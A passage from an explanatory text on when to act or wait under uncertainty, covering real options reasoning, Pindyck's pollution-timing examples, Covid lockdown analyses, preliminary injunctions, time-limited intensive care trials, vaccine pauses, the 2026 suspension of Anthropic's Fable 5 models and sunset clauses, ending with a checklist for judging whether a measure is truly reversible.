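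| Last safe moment | 6 p.m. If there is no order by then, everyone stays. | Not as advice. Several experiments used countdowns to limit time or create pressure. |

A paragraph of reasons under an AI recommendation may not help people who are in a hurry. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations followed the AI more often, largely because they accepted more wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not improve. The most persuasive explanations also slowed them down. Designers can put the reasons on a second screen for anyone who has time to check them.

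The last safe moment should probably appear as a clock time, such as 6 p.m., rather than a running countdown. In the alien experiment, the one-minute timer was only a suggestion. It turned red at zero and counted into negative numbers, but people could still answer. Even so, people worked much faster and accepted more bad advice when the timer was on screen.

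## Acting now or waiting for information

At 5:15 p.m. the mayor's screen shows 6 p.m. as the last safe moment, which leaves 45 minutes in which new information might arrive. A choice that can wait may be worth more than its expected value today, because the person choosing can use whatever they learn in the meantime. Economists call this real options reasoning. A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder buys if the price rises and otherwise does nothing. A postponable decision works much the same way, and making it uses up the option.

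Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop land or leave it wild when nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness. The planner can develop the land later but cannot undo the development. If better information is coming, leaving the land wild has extra value, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

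### A factory that can wait a year

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains the business version with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The company discounts future money at 10% a year and cannot resell the factory.

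If the company builds now, it can expect widgets worth $1,100 in today's money, for a profit of $300. By a standard analysis, the company should therefore build. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

Waiting loses the $100 from this year's widget, but paying the $800 a year later saves $73. Waiting also lets the company avoid a bad investment if the price falls, since a factory built next year would then cost $727 in today's money and earn only $500. The price has a 50% chance of falling, so avoiding that loss is worth $114. Apart from rounding, these amounts add up to the $86.

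*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes the two kinds of value that the last two figures represent. The $114 is what environmental economists call the quasi-option value, which is what the information is worth to someone who waits. The $86 is the option value used by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in the standard text, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). This value also counts what the company loses and saves by waiting.

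If the factory cost less than about $642, the company should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the risk of regret. It should also build at once if it can't wait, perhaps because a patent is about to expire. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a company should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

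### Irreversible costs and irreversible damage

The factory's owners can regret building too soon, but waiting a year does them no lasting harm. With a public threat, waiting can also do permanent harm. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, contrasted a policy's sunk costs, which nobody can recover, with its "sunk benefits", the permanent damage it prevents. The first are a reason to wait, and the second are a reason to act early. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits ignores both effects, so it can lead to acting too soon or too late.

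In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) worked through an invented example. A government can pay $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant permanently, either today or in ten years. Industry emits 300,000 tons a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains. In ten years, this figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and the government will not know which until then. At a discount rate of 4%, a dollar in ten years is worth 67 cents today.

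If emissions continued forever at $20 a ton, they would do $2.5 billion of damage in today's money. Preventing this now for $2 billion would gain $0.5 billion. The government could instead wait ten years and pay only if the damage has risen to $30 a ton, which has a 50% chance of happening. Ending emissions would then prevent $3.75 billion of damage, for a gain of $1.75 billion. Adjusted for the odds and the delay, that gain is worth about $0.587 billion today, so waiting is better by about $0.087 billion.

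Pindyck found the same difference by comparing what the government forgoes by acting now with what it gains:

forgone = K × (1 − ½e^(−rT))

gained = D × (1 − e^(−rT)) + ½ × L × e^(−rT)

K is the $2 billion payment, r is the discount rate and T is the ten-year delay. D is the $2.5 billion of damage at $20 a ton, and L is the $1.25 billion of damage at $10 a ton. By acting now, the government gives up the chance to keep its $2 billion for ten years and perhaps never spend it. This chance is worth $1.330 billion.

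The total gain is $1.243 billion. Of this, $0.824 billion is the damage from ten more years of emissions. The other $0.419 billion is the damage from later emissions if the harm per ton turns out to be low and a government that waited never adopts the policy. If the harm turns out to be high, emissions stop in year ten at the latest, so later emissions don't affect the comparison.

| Case | Forgone by acting now | Gained by acting now | Better choice |
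|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Only 1% of the pollution disappears each year | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act |
| The government can recover 90% of its payment in year ten | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Act |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

When the pollution fades more slowly, each ton does more lasting damage, and acting becomes the better choice. Pindyck noted that greenhouse gases fade at about 0.5% a year, and at that rate the same formula gives a gain of about $1.66 billion from acting now.

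If 90% of the payment is recoverable, the government can act now and cancel the policy in year ten if the damage turns out to be low. This greatly reduces what it gives up by acting. It also reduces the gain, because emissions resume after a cancellation, but by less. Acting now is better than waiting only if the government can recover more than about 75% of its payment. Below 62.5%, being able to cancel makes no difference, because cancelling would do more harm than the refund is worth.

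Acting now can also be better when the first step is cheap. In another version, the government could choose how far to cut emissions, and each further ton cost more to eliminate than the last. Waiting was better when the first ton cost $4,000, but cutting emissions by about 60% immediately was better when it cost $1,000.

No general rule determines whether the sunk cost of acting or the permanent damage from waiting will matter more, so officials have to estimate both. Pindyck's 1998 paper describes models by Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent and a government learns about the damage over time. If reducing pollution had no sunk cost, faster learning was a reason to pollute less at first. If it did have a sunk cost, uncertainty could either strengthen or weaken the case for early reductions.

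### The good news principle

In the last row of the table, waiting is better by $0.506 billion, compared with $0.087 billion in the base case. This is surprising because damage of $40 a ton is worse than anything in the base case and might seem a reason to hurry.

If the damage turns out to be $40 a ton, the government can still end emissions in year ten. The pollution from the first ten years does the same damage on average with either range, because $0 and $40 have the same average as $10 and $30. But if the damage turns out to be zero, a government that acted early has spent $2 billion on a policy that does no good from then on. The wider range therefore increases the possible regret from acting too soon. Pindyck called this the "good news principle", because the advantage of waiting depends only on the outcome that is good for society.

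Pindyck based the name on Bernanke's "bad news principle" for investors, under which only bad outcomes affect whether to wait. In the factory example, the gain from waiting would still be $86 if the price could rise to $1,000 instead of $150, because the company would own a factory after the price rise whether or not it had waited.

The principle assumes that average damage stays the same, so it does not mean that officials can ignore catastrophes. If scientists find that the worst case is worse than they thought, and the best case is no better, the average rises, and so does the harm from waiting. The principle also assumes that the policy will work as well later as it would now. The mayor cannot evacuate the town at midnight, so a possible disaster is a strong reason to act before six. *The New Normalcy and the Pandemic Threat* (Scandizzo and Knudsen, 2024) similarly treats a government's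 chance to respond early to an outbreak as an option that expires.

When a policy will still be available later, waiting can be worth a great deal. In a second model in Pindyck's 2001 paper, the government could act at any time but could never recover its payment. The damage per ton varied unpredictably, by about 20% a year. Acting was best only when the expected benefits were more than twice the costs, even though the pollution never faded.

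### Closing the bars for two weeks

On 17 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the economist John Quiggin used option value to argue for closing bars and cinemas at once instead of waiting two weeks to see what happened. If the virus turned out to be contained, the government could reopen them, and the loss would be two weeks of business. But if the virus was spreading in them, the harm from leaving them open would last well beyond two weeks. Closing them therefore left the government with more choices than waiting would.

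Quiggin thought this reasoning nearly always favoured early, aggressive action. The exception was an event planned for some months later. Organisers who delayed cancelling would lose more if they eventually had to cancel, but they would keep the chance of going ahead.

*Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes* (Hondou, 2020) proves a related result, that in a simple model of an epidemic, society cannot return to its earlier state without extra spending once infections have risen. A government can reopen a bar, but it has to pay to bring infections back down.

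One of Quiggin's readers objected that early overreactions can be hard to reverse, and asked what would have happened if the Americans had "just nuked Cuba" early in the missile crisis. Because a nuclear strike would have been irreversible, option reasoning would have counted heavily against it, as it did against an air strike. A two-week closure is much easier to undo, but not always as easy as Quiggin assumed. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely remove regulations. In Pindyck's example, this would mean the government could recover less of its payment, which strengthens the case for waiting.

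### Lockdowns and future vaccines

Van Wijnbergen (2022), in *Lockdowns as Options*, compared a possible vaccine to a binary option, which pays a fixed amount if something happens and nothing otherwise. A vaccine can help only people who are still alive when it arrives. Lockdowns delay infections, so more people live long enough to have that chance. In the simplest version of the model:

expected extra survivors = chance of an effective vaccine × extra people still alive when it arrives

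A fuller model simulated an epidemic in which each infected person at first infected three others. By day 320, when the vaccine was due, 97% of the population had caught the virus without a lockdown, compared with 40% under repeated lockdowns. Van Wijnbergen used the record of past vaccine development to estimate the chance of success at 2.7% or 3.8%, depending on how well the vaccine worked. At these odds, the option made up about a tenth of the lockdowns' total benefit, and the rest came from deaths that the lockdowns would prevent or delay even without a vaccine. If a vaccine had been certain, the option would have made up nearly 80%.

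These low estimates describe a single vaccine candidate, but many teams were working at once. If 20 candidates each had an independent 3.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 54%. Real candidates are not fully independent, because they may fail for the same reason, but the true chance was probably well above 3.8%. At a 50% chance of success, the option accounts for about 60% of the total benefit in van Wijnbergen's figures. The total leaves out the economic cost of the lockdowns, so it cannot show whether they were worthwhile.

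In *Counting the costs of COVID-19*, Kent (2020) found that a British study by David Miles, Mike Stedman and Adrian Heald omitted option value. The study compared 13 more weeks of lockdown from June 2020 with several ways of easing it. By mid-September, weekly deaths fell to 13 in one scenario with continued lockdown and rose to 7,572 in another where it was eased. The study counted deaths only up to that point, as if the two situations were equally good starting points for the autumn.

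Miles and colleagues replied that a country with few past infections would have more people still at risk when it reopened. Kent accepted this and agreed that a temporary lockdown "only delays the inevitable" if nothing improves in the meantime. But doctors had already found that the drug dexamethasone reduced deaths. Kent imagined one such discovery every three months, each reducing the death rate by 8%. After three discoveries, an infected person would be about 22% less likely to die than at the start of the pandemic. Delaying an infection could therefore save a life even without a vaccine.

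### When to enter a lockdown and when to leave

Huberts and Thijssen (2023), in *Optimal timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions during an epidemic*, calculated the best times to start and end a lockdown, using figures partly based on Britain. In their model, it was best to start soon after the first infections, because a lockdown prevents the most new infections at the beginning. Real-options models, by contrast, often recommend waiting until the benefits of a costly step are clear. If many people already had the virus when the government discovered the epidemic, it was best never to start a lockdown.

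Waiting had a small value when there were only a few cases, because the outbreak might die out by itself. Once a lockdown had begun, it was best to continue until almost nobody was infected or until almost everyone had been. The government did best to impose all its measures at once and then relax them in stages.

Huberts and Thijssen assume that the government knows how fast the virus spreads and that people who recover stay immune. The only uncertainty is who happens to catch the virus and when they recover. They acknowledge that other models give mixed answers, and that delaying is better in some of them.

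Gollier (2020), in *Pandemic economics*, asked how much of the population a government should confine to eliminate a virus if it does not know how fast the virus will spread but will find out within weeks. In the model, if the government knows that each infected person would infect 1.5 others without confinement, it is best to confine 70.7% of people. If the number is equally likely to be 1 or 2, it is best to start by confining 66.2%. Uncertainty about the spread therefore slightly weakens the case for strict early measures, although the government still confines most people.

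Gollier called the result surprising and admitted that the model offers no intuitive explanation for it. The model also leaves out deaths and assumes a risk-neutral government. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Optimal dynamic confinement under uncertainty and learning* notes that other kinds of learning clearly call for more suppression at the start. The advice depends on what the government expects to learn. A government waiting for a better treatment has good reason to delay infections, while one about to learn that the virus hardly spreads may regret very strict measures.

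### When waiting is worth nothing

The hurricane example shows how option value can disappear. As before, evacuating loses 10 points, and staying loses 100 if the town floods. At 2 p.m. the chance of flooding is 25%. Suppose the 5 p.m. forecast will change it to either 2% or 48%, with equal probability. An evacuation that starts after 5 p.m. loses 14 points instead of 10, because more people have to leave in the dark. If the mayor evacuates at 2 p.m. and cancels at 5 p.m., the town recovers 5 of the 10 points.

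| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Evacuate at 2 p.m. whatever the forecast | 10 points |
| Evacuate at 2 p.m. and cancel if the chance of flooding falls to 2% | 8.5 points |
| Wait until 5 p.m. and evacuate if the chance rises to 48% | 8 points |
| Wait for the 11 p.m. forecast | 25 points |

Waiting until 5 p.m. is the mayor's best plan, though only by a small margin. If cancelling recovered 80% of the points instead of half, evacuating at 2 p.m. with the option to cancel would lose 7 points and become the best plan.

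If the forecast could only move the chance of flooding to 15% or 35%, the mayor would evacuate in both cases, so the information would have no option value and waiting for it would lose 4 points. Waiting for the 11 p.m. forecast is much worse, because it comes after the 6 p.m. limit.

Some uncertainty will remain however long people wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* concludes that if nobody can resolve the ignorance, "there is nothing to be gained by delay."

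Waiting can help even without new information if the action can be carried out better later. If the town has two buses at 2 p.m. and six more are due at three, the mayor might wait an hour even though the new forecast won't arrive until five.

### Where the probabilities come from

Option value depends on probabilities that somebody has to estimate. In June 2020, for example, nobody could look up the chance of a vaccine by winter. A critic may fairly say that an analyst can justify almost any delay or lockdown by inventing a suitable probability.

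Kent pointed out that the British study's decision not to assign a value to the situation in mid-September makes sense only if improvements are so unlikely, or would help so little, that they hardly matter. Some people may believe this, but Kent argued that researchers who rely on this belief should state it clearly and defend it.

To get an estimate from policymakers who do not want to name a probability, Kent also suggested asking how much the country should pay a "mercenary genie" to replace a raging epidemic with a nearly suppressed one. They still have to think about future treatments to answer, but the question makes it harder to value the difference at zero by accident.

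Often a rough estimate is enough. In the factory example, the company should wait unless it is more than 88% sure that the price will rise. A manager who puts the chance at 50% and one who puts it at 80% should therefore both wait. If two advisers' estimates fall on opposite sides of a break-even point like this, they at least know which estimate to discuss.

### Waiting one more week

People can also use option value as an excuse for delay. An official who dislikes every available choice can repeatedly put off a decision by saying that waiting keeps options open. Quiggin complained in March 2020 that policymakers seemed to be waiting until they were sure a measure was necessary. Option reasoning does not require certainty, and an official who waits for certainty may lose the best options.

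Kent showed that a series of reasonable-looking delays can add up to a bad decision. Suppose 100 people died last week, and the government considers a week of lockdown as bad as 100 deaths. Deaths rise by 15% a week without a lockdown and fall by 30% a week with one, as in two of the British study's scenarios.

If the government looks only one week ahead, it expects 115 deaths without a lockdown and 70 with one. Saving 45 lives does not justify the lockdown, so the government waits. In the fifth week a lockdown would save 79 lives, which is still not enough. But over the five weeks, 775 people die without a lockdown, compared with 194 if it had started at once. An immediate lockdown would have saved 581 lives at a cost equivalent to 500 lives. The weekly comparison is misleading because it ignores the later deaths that each week's infections lead to. Protos, the medical system that looked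 only one short period ahead, could make a similar mistake about whether to keep computing.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and that the chance to act can pass. Delay is better only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will become more beneficial. Someone who asks for more time should therefore be able to say what information or improvement they expect, when it will arrive, which results would change the decision, and what further harm the delay will do, including harm that appears only later. The forecaster who wants to wait until 5 p.m. can do this, but an adviser who only wants to "see how things develop" cannot, and the mayor should treat that advice as a recommendation to accept the default outcome.

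## Interim measures that can be undone

In the hurricane example, whether to evacuate at 2 p.m. or wait depends on how much of the loss the town would recover by cancelling the evacuation, so the mayor needs to know that amount. A measure is often easy to stop, but some of its effects may continue.

### The parts of an interim measure

Anyone who orders an interim measure has to settle six things about it. The table shows them for a small version of the evacuation, in which the mayor asks only the people on the lowest streets to leave.

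| Part | The mayor's measure |
|---|---|
| Scope | The 600 residents of the four lowest streets |
| Start | 3 p.m., because the chance of flooding is above the 10% action threshold |
| Expiry date | Noon tomorrow, unless the mayor renews it |
| Triggers for review | The 5 p.m. forecast. If the storm is still on course, the whole town leaves; if it has clearly turned, everyone goes home. |
| Who may end it | The mayor, or the emergency manager if nobody can reach the mayor |
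| Who bears the cost if it was wrong | The town pays for buses and beds, and residents lose an evening's work |

An expiry date ends an interim measure even if everyone has moved on to other problems, whereas a trigger works only if somebody is watching for it. Suppose a council could end a measure at any monthly meeting, but other business left only a one-in-five chance of discussing it each time. The measure would last five months on average, even if every member wanted to end it at the first meeting.

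An automatic end isn't always safe, though. If the road is still under water at noon, residents should not drive home just because the order has expired. When letting a measure lapse could be more dangerous than extending it, someone should be responsible for deciding, shortly before it expires, whether to renew it.

### How judges act before a trial

Courts have more practice with interim measures than most institutions. A lawsuit can take years, and before it ends one side may do something that no judgment can reverse. *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) gives the examples of selling a disputed pet, tearing down a disputed house and exporting a disputed Vermeer. A judge can prevent this with a preliminary injunction, which orders a party to do or not do something until the trial is over.

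In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on less evidence and without hearing the other side. The order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for up to 14 more. A preliminary injunction can last until the judgment, but the judge must give the other side a chance to respond before issuing it. An official could similarly set a shorter time limit on a measure when the evidence for it is weaker.

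In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that judges should choose whichever course risks the smaller irreparable loss. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if:

P × harm to the applicant from refusal > (1 − P) × harm to the other side from granting

P is the applicant's chance of winning at trial. Only irreparable harm counts, meaning harm the court cannot remedy afterwards. Suppose the applicant has a 40% chance of winning and would suffer 10 points of irreparable harm from a refusal, while the other side would suffer 3 from an injunction. Then 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is more than 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the judge should grant the injunction even though the applicant will probably lose at trial.

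The break-even chance is 3 ÷ 13, or about 23%. This is an action threshold of the kind Protos used, with harm from a needless injunction in place of harm from needless treatment. Making the order easier to undo lowers this threshold. If the applicant can compensate the other side for 2 of its 3 points of harm, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. But if the judge has overlooked some lasting damage and the other side would lose 15 points, the threshold is 60% and the injunction is a mistake.

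In Posner's case, a distributor of surgical staplers sued its supplier for ending their contract. The distributor held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, which dealers might now refuse to buy. A court can usually compensate for such a loss after the trial, but this supplier was insolvent, so the distributor would probably never have collected the money. The trial judge ordered the supplier to honour the contract for the time being. The distributor posted a $5 million bond, a guarantee to cover the supplier's losses if the order proved wrong.

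Two months later the supplier filed for bankruptcy and blamed the injunction. Posner doubted this because the supplier had never asked the trial judge to lift the injunction. The appeal court let it stand, but Posner accepted that an injunction can push a company into bankruptcy and that money from the bond might come too late to save it. An order that lasts only until the trial can therefore do permanent damage.

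### Objections to the formula

In *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, Mullenix attacked the attempt to turn legal judgement into arithmetic. Judge Will, in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, reported the criticism that the formula and stricter review on appeal together virtually abolished trial judges' usual discretion. Posner had written that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and that judges usually cannot put numbers on the factors. Judges may not need exact numbers. With harms of 10 and 3, for example, every estimate of P above 23% leads to the same order.

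A judge who estimates P in a hurry may also be biased. Cogdill (2024) argues that the legal standard should limit the effect of judges' biases on these decisions. When the aim is to keep options open, Bray would have judges give P less weight and look mainly at the harm from acting, the harm from not acting, and what they will learn about both as the case goes on. Posner's formula has no term for learning, so it leaves out the option of a two-week order, which might be best if the judge expects to see the supplier's accounts in two weeks. Practice seems to be moving away from Bray's approach, as Bray (2025) reports in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* that federal courts increasingly look only at who is likely to win.

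Brooks (2023) questions whether uncertainty should change the rules at all. Judges are sometimes unsure of the law even after a full trial, and people then expect them to rule on their best guess about the law rather than their sense of fairness. At P = 0.4, the judge's best guess is that the applicant has no right to what it wants. The Supreme Court's test also requires the applicant to show that it is "likely to succeed on the merits", as quoted in Election Law Blog's *Trump Campaign Reply Brief in PA Federal Case Ignores Binding Supreme Court*. If "likely" means more likely than not, a party with a 40% chance gets no injunction, however lopsided the harms.

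Brooks's objection seems weaker outside the courtroom. Nobody needs a legal right in order to be evacuated, and the mayor reasonably acts on a 25% chance of flooding. But the objection has some force when a measure takes something away from people who have probably done nothing wrong.

A mistaken injunction can also give the applicant gains it never has to return, such as customers won while a competitor was off the market. The legal scholar Douglas Lichtman proposed counting these gains too. *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits* (2007) argues in response that they should count for less than irreparable injuries, partly because judges are more likely to miscalculate the gains.

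Bonds make applicants more careful because they have to pay if they were wrong. However, *Preserving Preliminary Relief* argues that requiring larger bonds would keep vulnerable people from going to court. Public officials usually post no bond, so the people affected by a mistaken emergency measure tend to bear the loss unless the government has promised compensation.

### Time-limited trials of intensive care

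When an elderly patient becomes critically ill, doctors often can't tell whether intensive care will help. If they don't admit the patient, they may never find out. In a time-limited trial, they agree with the patient or family to give the treatment for a fixed period, then continue it if the patient has responded or withdraw it if it is failing. *Admission to intensive care* gives two reasons for such trials: doctors can predict the outcome more reliably once they have seen how the patient responds, and families who were too overwhelmed to decide on the first day have time to understand the situation.

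*Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to test time-limited trials in several intensive care units. The researchers trained doctors to offer them as the normal approach for patients with advanced illnesses, and compared patients treated before and after the training. The results, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, covered 209 patients. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, and the share of patients on a ventilator fell from 86% to 73%. About 58% died in hospital in both periods.

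Other changes in the hospitals could explain part of the difference, because the study had no separate comparison group. A sample of this size could also miss a rise or fall in deaths of up to about 13 percentage points. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* combined ten randomised trials of other ways to support families' decisions and, reassuringly, found no overall effect on deaths. Among patients who died, those in the intervention groups spent about two fewer days in intensive care.

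When the trial period ends, the family and doctors can again choose whether to go on, but they cannot give back the days the patient spent on a ventilator, which may have been among the patient's last. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* treats this as a harm and reports that only 26% of patients aged 80 and over had recovered their earlier level of functioning after a year. Like the naval quarantine of 1962, a time-limited trial puts the irreversible step last, because doctors can start treatment and stop it later but cannot resume it if the patient then dies.

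### Ten days without a vaccine

On 13 April 2021, two US health agencies recommended a pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* attributes the pause to six reports of a rare blood clot in the veins that drain the brain. About seven million people had received the vaccine. A committee of outside advisers met the next day and put off its decision until it had more evidence. By its next meeting, on 23 April, doctors had confirmed 15 cases of clotting in about eight million doses, or roughly two per million. The committee recommended resuming use of the vaccine, and the agencies ended the pause that day and added a warning about clots.

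The pause was narrow because two other vaccines remained available, and officials used it to learn how rare the clots were. Although they could restore the supply within days, they could not protect anyone who had missed an appointment and caught the virus. Many people also worried that the pause would damage trust in all Covid-19 vaccines.

The measured damage to trust was small. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports two large online surveys of US adults. Among unvaccinated people, the proportion who were hesitant was already rising before the pause, kept rising during it, and levelled off afterwards. The surveys cannot show what would have happened without the pause, because it applied to the whole country.

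People's reactions also varied around the average, depending on how much they trusted the health authorities. Those whom the pause made less willing to get vaccinated were less inclined towards every Covid-19 vaccine. Despite the new warning, about a fifth of the 30 people in the surveys who had the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after the pause said nobody had told them about the clots, although this sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

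Europe allows a better comparison because only some countries there paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in mid-March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference in later uptake between countries that paused and countries that didn't, either for that vaccine or for all vaccines combined. People in countries that didn't pause also heard about the pauses, so confidence may have fallen everywhere, which this comparison would miss. Even so, the result is evidence against skipping a justified safety check just to protect public confidence.

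The Johnson & Johnson vaccine never recovered its earlier position. In May 2022 US regulators limited it to adults who could not or would not take another Covid-19 vaccine. They set this limit because of the clots, so the pause did not cause that loss.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

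Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, which was far more people than the order named.

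Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 gave little protection, because attackers could use another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the Atlantic Council notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. An unnamed White House official quoted by the Atlantic Council said the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

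On 26 June the government let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| What the order affected | Position from 1 July |
|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 | Restored worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow |
| Access to Mythos 5 | Restored only for approved US organisations. Other partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting. |
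| How Fable 5 behaves | A new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests |
| Anthropic's commitments to the government | Earlier access for government testers, coordination on future models and reports of malicious activity |

The filter and the commitments may well be improvements, but with them in place, lifting the order did not return things to how they were on 11 June. Anthropic's customers had also learned that a model they relied on could disappear in an evening. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant reputational harm" from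 such government actions. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers left.

Other developers changed their behaviour too. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes how OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on 26 June. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center, which is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, argues that the order acts as an implicit threat to companies that decline a "voluntary" review. The government had announced plans for that review before the order, so the order cannot be the review's only cause. The rules for the review were still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s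 New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

The controls lacked several parts of a well-designed interim measure. The government published no criteria for imposing or lifting the controls, and Anthropic had to negotiate their end in private with the department that had imposed them. Their legal basis was also unclear. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the models never left American servers, so it is debatable whether letting a foreigner use one counts as an export.

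The Atlantic Council proposes that such orders require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have brought the models back sooner, because this order lasted only 19 days, but it would have limited how long the government could hold out in the negotiations. For a measure this short, a quick appeal against the written finding would probably have helped Anthropic's users more.

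### Do temporary measures end?

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Several well-known emergency measures had sunset clauses but still lasted for decades.

| Measure | What it took to continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, passed eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings | A parliamentary vote every six months, later every year | Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
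| US emergency over Iran, declared in 1979 | A yearly notice from the president | Presidents of both parties renewed it for more than 40 years |
| 16 surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act of 2001 | A new law by the end of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several renewals. |
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020 | A Commons vote every six months, with a two-year limit on most temporary powers | Most had ended by March 2022, some of them early |
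| Canada's emergency over the 2022 protest blockades | Parliament's approval, and a renewal after 30 days | The government ended it after nine days |

These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember temporary laws that survived better than ones that expired. The emergencies also differed. Canadian police cleared the blockades within days, while the conflict in Northern Ireland continued for over twenty years after the 1974 Act. The table cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes came from the design of the laws.

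An expiry date alone may achieve little. The president both uses and renews the emergency powers over Iran, and needs only to sign a notice to renew them. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto its decision. Members of Parliament did vote on renewing the 1974 Act, but a politician who lets a terrorism law lapse risks being blamed for the next attack, while the people the law wrongly affects are few and have little influence. Under the Coronavirus Act, members had to keep or reject all the temporary powers together, so they couldn't drop a bad power without losing the useful ones.

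Canada's law requires more of a government. Ministers must explain the emergency to Parliament within about a week, and an inquiry must follow however the emergency ends. The inquiry into the 2022 emergency found that the government had met the legal standard for declaring it, but a federal court ruled in 2024 that it had not. An inquiry can't undo a measure, but it makes a mistaken one harder to repeat, and ministers who know that someone will examine their reasons have more cause to stop when those reasons no longer apply.

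A sunset clause can also be useful when the law survives. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US government was using a Patriot Act power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That power came up for renewal in 2015, which gave critics an occasion to use what they had learned. It lapsed briefly, and Congress brought it back only in a form that ended the government's bulk collection.

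The UK Covid inquiry has called for time limits on emergency rules, so officials may soon have to choose expiry dates more often. They can set each date for just after new evidence is due, require a fresh reason for each renewal, let lawmakers renew the powers one at a time, and give the renewal decision to someone other than the person who uses the powers.

### Before calling an action reversible

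An AI assistant that labels an option "reversible" may be reporting only that somebody has the power to stop it. Before it uses the word, it should ask:

1. If the measure ended tomorrow, what would return to normal, and how soon? Residents of the lowest streets could be home in an hour, but a hospital patient might need days to recover from the move.
2. What might people do in the meantime that they cannot take back? A shop owner who expects a flood may throw away a week's fresh food.
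3. Will the measure reach people it was not meant for? If neighbours on higher ground see the buses and leave too, they may fill the shelter.
4. What happens on the expiry date if nobody does anything?
5. Who can end it, and would they have a reason to keep it going?
6. Who pays if it was a mistake, and will the money arrive in time to help?
7. Will it change what people do next time? Some residents who leave for nothing today may refuse to leave for the next storm.

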